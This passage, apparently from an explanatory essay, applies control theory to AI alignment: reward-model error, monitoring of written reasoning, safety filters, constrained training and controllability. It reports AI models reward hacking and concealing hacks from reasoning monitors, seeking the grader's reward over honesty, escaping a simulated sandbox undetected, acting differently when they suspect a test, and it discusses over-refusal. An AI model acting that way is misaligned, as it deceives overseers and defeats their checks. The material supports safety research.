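new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

If the model had drifted too far, the penalty rose by up to 2% per update, and if it had drifted less than intended, the penalty fell. Ziegler and colleagues called this a proportional controller. But because each update multiplies the previous penalty, the penalty accumulates past errors and can settle only when the drift is on target, as with integral action.

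That loop has a good sensor, because the trainer can compute the probabilities directly from the two models. But it regulates only how far the model moves, not in which direction, so the model can drift up to the limit by giving better answers or by giving answers that merely score well.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out what happens when the score is wrong. The formula above has an exact solution, in which the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to

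π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is a confident fabrication. People who checked the facts would give the fabrication 0 and any other answer 1. The reward model also gives the other answers 1, but it gives the fabrication 3.

| Penalty β | Share of fabrications | Average score from reward model | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
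| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.50 | 0.25 |

Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 hardly matters, but after halving it again, fabrications make up most of the output, because the factor in their favour, e^(2/β), rises from 55 to 2,981. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, in general, the gap between training on an imperfect reward and training on a perfect one also grows exponentially with the size of the reward's error and with 1/β. Their experiments on safety and summarisation suggest that common training algorithms get less reward for a given drift than the formula allows, so a real model would not follow these percentages exactly.

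A reward model can also go out of date, because people's preferences may change after they make the comparisons it is trained on. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite work that gives older comparisons exponentially less weight and shows that the resulting loss stays bounded, whereas a standard method that weights all the data equally gets worse as preferences drift. Giving old data less weight also makes the reward model a noisier sensor. If each month's comparisons count for 90% as much as those of the month after, a year-old comparison keeps 28% of its weight, and the whole archive carries only as much weight as ten months of fresh data.

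Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that the drift penalty limits how far a model can optimize a bad reward but does not fix the reward. That seems right, and the table shows why developers cannot simply make β large. At β = 1 the model hardly learns to fabricate, but it would also hardly learn any other behavior that earned two extra points.

### Written reasoning as a second sensor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that an ordinary language model caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks when it read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Agents often stated in their reasoning that they planned to subvert the task.

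Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack may lead it to hack without mentioning it. Google applied such a penalty by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

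If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging by the language of the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

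This happens because a model that gives up a hack loses the reward the hack earns, while a model that leaves a few words out of its reasoning loses almost nothing. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This keeps the reasoning usable as a sensor, but it rules out one way of acting on what the sensor shows. Some pressure remains even then, because a company that repeatedly changes its training until the reasoning looks clean is also selecting for reasoning that looks clean, only more slowly.

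Training can change a model's written reasoning even when nobody intends it to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with open models, reports that models trained with a penalty for drifting from a reference model still learned to hack, but their reasoning made them appear to be solving the problem properly. One possible explanation is that the penalty applied to every word the model wrote, including its reasoning. The reference model's reasoning was about solving problems, so the model could hack with the smallest penalty by continuing to write that kind of reasoning and changing only the code.

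Models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the numbers in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

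A monitor that cannot rely on a model's reasoning has to rely on its actions. In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated sequences of actions.

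### Models that track their grader

In the examples so far, the model found a particular gap between the reading and the true quantity. A more general strategy is to work out what the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, is likely to reward, and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' goals behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

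A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership prefers by changing what a model believed about each. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training.

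| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| earlier | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, since the leadership wanted honesty in the first column. The late version followed the grader in both columns, and its reasoning often made the choice explicit. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their preferences between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack had a similar effect, increasing the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

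These results come from models without safety training, and the trend varied between evaluations, so they do not establish how strongly any released model seeks reward. They do provide a better kind of evidence than ordinary testing, because the late version's 9% looks like a strong commitment to honesty until the model's belief about the grader changes. The pumps distinguished the two neighbours with ponds in the same way.

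The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it in more varied situations, including some where that lesson leads to bad scores. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works here, because a model that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks in every situation, so training never penalises it. More variety might even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

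### Systems that notice the measurement

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability*, a concept similar to observability, as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Both are harder to tell if the system behaves differently when it is being measured.

Suppose a model behaves well when it detects that it is being tested and differently when it does not. Tests it can detect would give the same results for this model as for one that always behaves well, and more tests of that kind would not distinguish the two. Perrier's toy model had the same weakness, since different sets of weights gave the same score. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release.

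Current models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Tests lose their value to the extent that a model can distinguish them from real work and acts on the difference, which this figure alone does not show. If the model suspected a test in 96% of its real work too, the suspicion would not help it tell the two apart, and its behaviour in tests would still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It might even behave better in general because it thought somebody could be watching.

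In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately tested whether the models could distinguish an evaluation from real use, and found that the Claude models they compared could. 凤凰网 reports that AISI's December research also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored.

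It is less clear why models pay so much attention to tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model talked about alignment evaluations more and more during capabilities training. Researchers first assumed that it was trying to find out whether the scenario was real, but the answer seemed to make little difference to the model. In their toy environment, further training made the model favour hints about reward over direct instructions. If this generalises, awareness of tests is partly a by-product of tracking what the grader rewards, and making scenarios more realistic will address only one symptom of that tracking.

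Realism still helps, and AISI has built a tool that simulates ordinary deployment more closely. Apollo Research asks for access to models' internal workings, so that outside evaluators can look for awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words, and can run tests while altering its internal activity. This would add a sensor that does not depend on the model's choice of words. For a similar reason, Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models instead of stating them in the prompt. When a prompt did state what the grader and the user each wanted, some models recognised that it was a test. One of them, GPT-5.5, submitted the code that the user would prefer because it thought the test rewarded that, so a result that looked like loyalty to the user came from reward-seeking.

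### Can robust control absorb the error?

Measurement error is arguably not a new problem, since control engineers have always worked with bad sensors. In robust control, they design a feedback loop to perform acceptably for every error within a stated bound. If a thermometer is never wrong by more than 3 degrees, a controller with integral action will, under steady conditions, keep a room set to 20 degrees between 17 and 23, whatever the cause of the error. A similar guarantee applies to choosing among options. If no option's score is wrong by more than d, the option with the highest score is at most 2d worse than the best one available.

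The guarantee is sound, but it needs a bound on the error for every option the controller might choose, and developers usually know only the average error. In the example of the fabrications, the reward model's average error on the reference model's answers was 0.003, so it would have passed almost any accuracy check. After training with β = 0.25, its average error on the trained model's answers was about 2.2, because training had shifted the answers towards ones that the unchanged reward model scored wrongly. The worst error was 3, so the guarantee is only that the chosen answer is within 6 points of the best, which is uninformative because true scores in the example run from 0 to 1.

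Choosing the option with the highest score favors options whose scores are too high, even when nobody intends to exploit the measure. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, both following the same bell curve with an average of zero. The highest-scoring of ten options has an error of about 1.1 standard deviations on average. With a thousand options, the average is 2.3. The true value of the chosen option rises by the same amount, so searching more options still helps. But if a few options have enormous errors, a larger search will find those options, and their true value may be no better than average.

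Using several reward models as sensors can help. If five of them score the fabrication and only one is fooled, the fabrication averages 0.6 points, less than the 1 point for any other answer, so training will make it rarer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training on such an ensemble approaches the ideal result as the number of reward models grows, provided their errors are unbiased. Averaging does not remove an error the models share, and five networks fitted to the same people's judgements may well share those people's mistakes.

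The drift penalty can be seen as another way to make robust methods usable. It keeps the model near answers similar to those people have already judged, where the reward model's error is at least roughly known. Developers can also collect new judgements on the answers the model now gives, so that the checked region moves with the model. This amounts to recalibrating the sensor while the loop runs. In the example, it would expose the fabrications as soon as somebody checked the facts, but it would not help if the people comparing the answers believed the fabrications.

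## Keeping a system within limits

Target values and cost functions describe what a controller should aim for. A designer who cannot specify that correctly can instead list the states the system must never enter and allow everything else. For example, the designer of a lift can prohibit the doors from opening between floors without knowing where the passengers want to go.

Control engineers call the permitted states the *safe set*. They describe it with a function h that is zero or positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. If a quantity x must not exceed 10, then h = 10 − x, which is how far x is below the limit. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it always stays inside.

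One way to achieve this is to block any move that would make h negative. A *control barrier function* works more gradually, by limiting how much of the remaining room the system can use in one step:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x(t)), with α between 0 and 1

If h is nonnegative now, the right-hand side is too, so h stays nonnegative at every later step.

Suppose α = 0.3 and x = 8, which is 2 below the limit of 10. The system must keep at least 70% of that gap, or 1.4, so x can rise to 8.6 at most in the next step. If the controller proposes a move to 9.5, the filter reduces it to 8.6, but a move to 8.4 goes through unchanged. If the controller keeps proposing moves that are too large, x rises from 8.6 to 9.02, then 9.31, and approaches 10 without reaching it. With α = 1 the rule blocks only moves past 10, and with α = 0 it never lets x rise.

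A *safety filter* is a program that changes a controller's commands only as much as needed to keep the system within the safe set. It can be attached to any controller, including one that nobody fully understands. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes filters that adjust or override a language model's commands before they reach a machine's actuators.

### Looking ahead

The filter in the example could set x directly, but many systems respond more slowly. Suppose a car's brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from a wall and continues at the same speed for one more second, it will be 25 metres away. A filter that checks only the next position would allow this because the car would not have hit the wall yet, but it would then be too close to stop in time.

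The filter therefore needs a smaller safe set, which leaves out every state from which a violation is unavoidable. *Reachability analysis* finds this set by giving each state a value that measures how close the system will come to failure under the best possible control from then on. For the car, this is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The value is 5 at first and −15 a second later, so the filter should have made the car brake before then.

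Calculating the value of every state often takes too much computation, so a *predictive safety filter* searches at each step for one plan that would keep the system safe after the proposed action. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the plan as a backup. Otherwise, it follows the backup from the previous step. Ullrich and colleagues note that these filters rely on model-predictive control and protect only some AI systems. The filters also need a model that can predict the effects of braking.

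### Filters on a language model's words

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies the barrier condition to text. The state is the text so far, and the input is the next token. The language model gives every possible token a probability. A filter tries each token as the next one, starting with the most probable, and a classifier scores the resulting text. The filter keeps the token only if the score meets the barrier condition. Once the filter has kept 30 tokens, it rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and the system draws the next token from those 30.

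The task was to keep Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, writing positive text. Here h was the classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". In 100 continuations of the same opening sentence, a plain blocklist (α = 1) rejected an average of 210 tokens per text. The filter rejected 138 with α = 0.8 and 162 with α = 0.3. The gradual rule may reject fewer tokens because it keeps the text away from the boundary, where more of the likely next words are forbidden.

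The advantage was inconsistent in a later test. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) used 50 openings from Reddit for which the unfiltered model had written non-positive continuations. Another language model then rated the texts from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
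| α = 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| α = 0.8 | 299 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| α = 0.4 | 335 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| α = 0.2 | 575 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| α = 0 | about 10,500 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The strictest setting rejects any token that makes the text less positive, and one of its continuations broke down into hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter". At every other setting, the second model rated the filtered texts only modestly more positive than the unfiltered ones, even though the filter had kept h from going negative. This may be because the classifier was trained on complete texts, while the filter applies it to fragments.

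Checking one token at a time also blocks text that would have turned out well. In Miyaoka and Inoue's example, a strict filter would stop "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at "clumsy". They therefore built a version that checks three tokens at a time and chooses between several candidates that pass. With two candidates, all of its texts were positive, whereas 30% were not for a baseline that draws two unrestricted candidates and keeps the better one. This is expected, because the filter keeps drawing until two candidates pass. With five candidates, the baseline's texts were also all positive.

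Looking ahead makes the car's filter stricter, but it can make a text filter more lenient, because later words can make earlier ones acceptable. A text generator can also delete words that nobody has read yet. *RBCBF*, a 2026 method, uses this ability to go back to selected points and make corrections. It treats a violation as risk that builds up along the text.

### Penalties tuned by feedback

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built the limit into training, whereas a filter leaves the model unchanged. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The team trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. A harm score of zero marked the boundary between safe and unsafe. The aim was to maximise the reward while keeping every answer's harm score at or below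 zero.

They found this hard to guarantee for every answer, so they limited the average cost instead, which is a much weaker condition. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit. An adjustable offset tightens the limit, but the limit still applies only to the average.

Training then maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a penalty weight that changes along the way. In the usual version of this method,

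new λ = λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below zero

This is a feedback loop with the limit as its target value and λ as its input. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. Human evaluators judged the trained model more helpful and less harmful. The adjustable weight also balanced the two aims better than a fixed one.

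Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the update for λ is integral control. It therefore tends to overshoot, as the heated room did. λ keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. By then λ is often too high, so the cost keeps falling. λ then drops, and the cost rises above the limit again. Stooke and colleagues added proportional and derivative terms, which damped these swings in simulated robots. A language model trained with a badly tuned loop would presumably swing between refusing too much and too little.

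Some later methods restrict λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces it with a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the feedback but caps λ, and tests this on a model with only 70 million parameters. A fixed or capped weight can't oscillate without bound, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so whoever sets the weight has to know how large the rewards can get.

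### Recovering instead of refusing

Many AI guardrails block outputs they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be unsafe when the AI acts in the world. If an agent refuses to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle, the refusal can cause a crash.

The guardrail built by Pandya and colleagues has a monitor and a fallback policy. The monitor uses a value from reachability analysis: the smallest margin between the system and failure if the system does its best to stay safe from now on. While the monitor's estimate of this margin is positive, the agent's own action goes through. Otherwise, the fallback policy substitutes a safer one. Pandya and colleagues trained both parts together in a simulator by fine-tuning a Llama model with one billion parameters, which learned from outcomes such as collisions instead of from labels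 on text.

In the driving task, the model read a description of the car's position and the obstacles around it, then chose how to steer. Each system in this comparison steered for the whole drive.

| System | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|
| trained with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% |
| recovery guardrail | 77.3% |
| trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% |
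| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, prompted only | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 31.7% |

The OpenAI models had no training on the task and little or no time to reason, so the gap partly reflects the benefit of training. The guardrail's monitor also overestimated its fallback, recognising only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure, and stopped the simulation if it would. It had the fewest failures, but only because stopping ended the run, which a car on a real road cannot do. The cars reached their goal no more often than they did without the monitor. Adding a recovery policy barely helped because the monitor detected failures too late, like the filter that let the car get within 25 metres of the wall.

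In a shopping task, the guardrail had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, and the model the guardrail was built from succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to rank the three.

The guardrail also advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver to make it. The share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% for an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for one who listened only to urgent advice. With the second driver, the guardrail emphasised the danger and put its instruction in capitals. Such emphasis is helpful when the obstacle is real, but the safety specification covers collisions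 and not honesty, so it would not stop a guardrail from inventing dangers to prevent a collision.

### What the guarantee covers

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling the first token is enough to turn any function h that meets mild assumptions into a barrier function. This makes the method flexible, but it also means that the mathematical guarantee holds whether or not h captures harm. For example, a suitably smooth score for politeness would qualify just as a score for toxicity would.

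The guarantee also depends on the model of the dynamics. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to keep a set distance from the boundary. They state that their results are about the mathematical model and the score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". In 150 trials with a two-token transformer, no run crossed the boundary, but 1.3% breached the guaranteed margin. The theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, while a program acts in steps. Singh and colleagues consider this difference a plausible cause of the breaches.

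For a filter on tokens, the dynamics are trivial, since adding a word to a text produces that text plus the word. Almost all the difficulty is therefore in designing h. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply barriers to a model's internal activations. They note that developers do not know the safety constraints for language models in advance and have to learn them from data. Their guarantees therefore hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended property. Miyaoka and Inoue concede that designing h is about as hard as building a high-quality reward model.

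A learned h makes mistakes, and these matter more when the model is under attack. Suppose a classifier passes 95% of harmless texts and 1% of harmful ones. If 10% of the model's texts are harmful, about 0.1% of the texts that pass will be harmful. If a hostile prompt raises the share of harmful texts the model writes to 90%, about 9% of those that pass will be harmful, even though they all satisfy h ≥ 0.

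Another approach is to filter prompts, but no efficient filter can be guaranteed to work for every language model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They did not show that this is true of every model.

Deception is harder to capture than toxicity because the text does not contain all the relevant information. "I checked the brakes this morning" may be honest or a lie, but a classifier that reads only the text must give it the same score either way. To distinguish the two, it would need evidence about the brakes or about what the speaker believes.

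Manipulation raises a different problem, because each message in a conversation may be acceptable while the conversation as a whole has a harmful influence on the listener. A barrier against manipulation would have to track the listener's beliefs over time. Somebody would also have to define which ways of changing those beliefs are legitimate.

### When prohibitions are easier to state

A defender of safety filters can reply that listing a few forbidden outcomes is still easier than describing everything people want. This is often true when the harm is a measured quantity. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote barrier functions to keep a simulated car in its lane, and the car followed the same path under each function tested. Distance from the centre of the lane already measures the danger, so the exact formula hardly matters.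 Spending limits and access permissions are similar.

Designers can also set a limit without knowing exactly where harm begins, by placing it well short of where harm might start. This is harder with a target, which can be wrong in either direction. A cautious limit works only when excessive caution does little harm. A medical assistant that refuses to discuss doses in an emergency, for example, can endanger the patient.

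The reply is much weaker for a capable agent with an open-ended objective, because such an agent will exploit any harmful option the list omits and go as close as it can to the listed limits. An agent that gains from raising x will end up just below the limit of 10. If the harm really begins at 9, it will spend most of its time in the harmful range, while an agent with a target of 5 would never reach that range. A short list is most useful when the agent can do only a few things, or when its objective is already roughly right and the limits only have to catch its mistakes.

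Even when nobody can write h for the harm itself, a designer may still limit its consequences. A filter may not detect that an assistant is lying about an invoice, but it can hold any payment above $500 until a person approves it. This limits how much money one lie can cost without anyone's approval. The hold does not help a voter or a patient who is harmed by the false belief itself.

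## How far a language model can be steered

A filter can block unwanted text from a language model, but it cannot help a user who is unable to get a particular answer from the model. If no input could produce that answer, a better controller would not help either. Researchers began to study the controllability of language models in 2023. Nosrati and colleagues divide steering methods into three groups: changing the model's input, editing its weights, and intervening in its internal activity while it runs. The first formal studies dealt with the input, which is all most users can change.

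### A conversation as a control system

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a control system, with each turn as one time step. The state x is an opening text at first, then whatever the model generates. The input u is anything the user can change, usually the prompt. A readout function turns each output into a measurement y, such as its length or a formality score.

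The *reachable set* from an opening x₀ after t turns contains every value of y that some sequence of t allowed inputs can produce. The model is *controllable* on a set of values if, after some number of turns, it can reach all of them from every opening. Suppose prompts can produce replies of 2, 3, 5 or 8 characters after the opening "Hi", but only 2, 3 or 5 after "Hello". If these are the only openings, the model is controllable on the lengths 2, 3 and 5.

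Unlike temperature, text comes in separate pieces. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write at most Vⁿ texts of n tokens, so its possible outputs are *countable*, meaning that someone could in principle list them. Even if formality can be any number from 0 to 1, the scores a model can reach are isolated points. Some standard methods estimate a reachable set by drawing a box around the observed values. If a model could only write texts scoring 0.1 or 0.9, the box would also cover every score in between. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the range into bins and accept any result within a chosen tolerance.

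### What short prompts can force

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied the smallest version of the problem, which is to make a model produce one chosen token. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make the chosen token the model's most likely continuation. The model always output its most likely token, so its output was not random. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, too many to try, so the team used algorithms that improve a prompt step by step.

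| Chosen token | Reached with at most ten prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| the passage's actual next token | over 97% |
| one of the 75 that the model considered most likely | at least 85% |
| drawn evenly from most to least likely (Falcon-7b only) | 46% |

Some of the tokens that had been least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. When the search found a prompt that worked for a token in the last row, the length needed hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been. An output's low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot be made to produce it.

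These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far a prompt can steer a single attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. The layer's output combines contributions from the passage and the prompt. If the passage moves the output too far from the desired one, the prompt cannot correct it. The largest shift a prompt can correct grows in proportion to the prompt's length. A whole model has many such layers with other operations between them, so this result does not limit what the whole model can produce. The experiments tested only single-token outputs, using models from 2023 with 7 to 40 billion parameters.

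Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, so a user who wants to reach a meaning can accept any sentence in the class. They call a sentence meaningful if people could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet, and a model "well-trained" if it produces such sentences with high probability and gibberish with low probability. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is a starting point from which the model will almost certainly produce that sentence within a limited number of steps.

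Soatto and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings. Their conclusion depends on a postulate that a well-trained model's mapping from meanings to meanings is effectively one-to-one and leaves none out, so a user can work backwards from any meaning to a prompt. This postulate already assumes most of the conclusion. They call it "the most fragile element" of their analysis and say that testing it would take experiments too large to be feasible. The paper is more useful for its definitions than as evidence about real chatbots.

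### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

Cheng and colleagues replaced the postulate with a test that anyone can run on a model without access to its internals. They draw requests at random from a chosen distribution, run the conversation and record which bins the results fall into.

Suppose there are N bins, and a bin counts as reachable if a random request leads to it with probability at least p. The chance that m independent samples all miss such a bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss at least one of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

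m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N samples. With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, this gives 104. In a check on one model, about 40 samples were already enough, so the bound was safe but somewhat wasteful. It makes no assumption about how the model works, which is a great advantage with a system that nobody can write equations for.

Controllability also requires the result to hold for different openings. The test therefore samples openings and keeps only the bins that the model reached from every sampled opening, to find bins that are reachable from at least 90% of all openings. With the paper's settings, the two bounds together require roughly 12,500 conversations per test.

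Keeping only bins reached from every sampled opening is stricter than the 90% rule. If the model can reach a bin from 95% of openings, a test with 60 sampled openings will keep that bin only about 5% of the time. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a range is controllable, but a range that fails may still be reachable from most openings.

### Five turns of correction

In the main experiment, three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had to write a story with a given level of formality. A separate network scored each reply. If the text missed the requested level, the next message said whether it was too formal or too informal, gave the requested and achieved levels, and asked the model to try again. Each conversation lasted up to five turns.

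With no examples in the first prompt, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all of them tended to write too formally. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that Gemma's controllable range covered barely half of the formality scale. With five example texts at different levels of formality, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 did not. One turn with examples worked better than five turns of correction without them for Qwen and Gemma, but worse for SmolLM3.

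The corrections stated both the direction and the size of the error, yet the models often overshot instead of settling on the target. Cheng and colleagues print three of Qwen's conversations, with these scores in per cent:

| Requested | First reply | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.65 | 12.27 | 25.24 | | |
| 76.19 | 64.04 | 76.31 | | |
| 96.31 | 99.72 | 99.64 | 99.62 | 99.64 |

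In the first two, one correction was enough. In the third, Qwen wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", changed the ending to "immediately" and then to "without delay", and on its fifth attempt went back to "at once". The remaining error of about three points is within the experiment's tolerance of ten, so the third counts as reaching the target, but the feedback was no longer useful.

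The controller may be partly at fault. Its correction message repeated the original target every time, like a heater rule that responds only to the current error. A person who kept getting 99 after asking for 96 might ask for 90 instead, which is roughly what integral action does. Cheng and colleagues left designing better controllers to future work.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the part of the scale that Gemma missed as provably unreachable by any admissible intervention. But the only admissible interventions were requests and corrections in a fixed form of words, and Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could produce the levels they asked for. The experiment therefore shows that asking for a numerical level of formality and then correcting the result is an unreliable way to control it, though a differently worded prompt might succeed.

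Across versions of Qwen from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, the controllable share of the formality scale kept growing with model size, while accuracy improved mostly among the smaller models. At 14 billion parameters, the average error was still about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing a level at random would give an error of one third, and writing every text at a formality of 0.5 would give exactly 0.25. The larger models' scores rose and fell with the requested level, but a user who needed a particular level could not have relied on these models to produce it.

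### Reaching a value and getting it on request

Results on one task poorly predicted results on another. The table gives the share of possible values on which each model was controllable when the prompt included five examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| formality | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

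Qwen was the most accurate of the three on formality and the worst on word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." SmolLM3 usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed the controllability test because its success depended on how the conversation had begun.

Two of the image-generation models, by contrast, produced the full range of colour saturation when asked for specific values, but the correlation between the request and the result was below 0.1. A user who wanted 30% saturation would not have known what to ask for, even though that level was reachable. A large reachable set is useful only if users can find the input that produces the output they want.

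The number of objects in an image was easier to control. The best image model, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, and its counts followed the requests closely. Accuracy varied widely by type of object. The models were worse at putting an object in a requested corner and tended to put it in the centre.

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only to the chosen requests, openings and measurement. They tested language models far smaller than today's leading ones, on simple attributes that a program can score. Measuring several attributes together quickly takes much more work, because three attributes with ten bins each can make a thousand combinations. For such cases, Cheng and colleagues suggest coarser categories, such as just "safe" and "unsafe".

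Amo Alonso and Pavone hope that regulators could use such tests as certificates. The sampling test's proof works for any distribution of prompts the tester chooses, but the resulting guarantee covers only that distribution, so their claim that a certificate of this kind holds whatever the distribution is too strong for this test. A model certified on polite requests could behave quite differently when users are rude to it.

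### Correcting a model from inside

A developer who can see a model's internal activity has more ways to steer it than a user does. As text passes through the network, each layer produces *activations*, long lists of numbers that the next layer processes. *Activation steering* changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights. Many versions apply the same change every time, which is open-loop control, but Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that uses feedback.

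Its sensor is a weighted sum of the activations,

z = w·h + b

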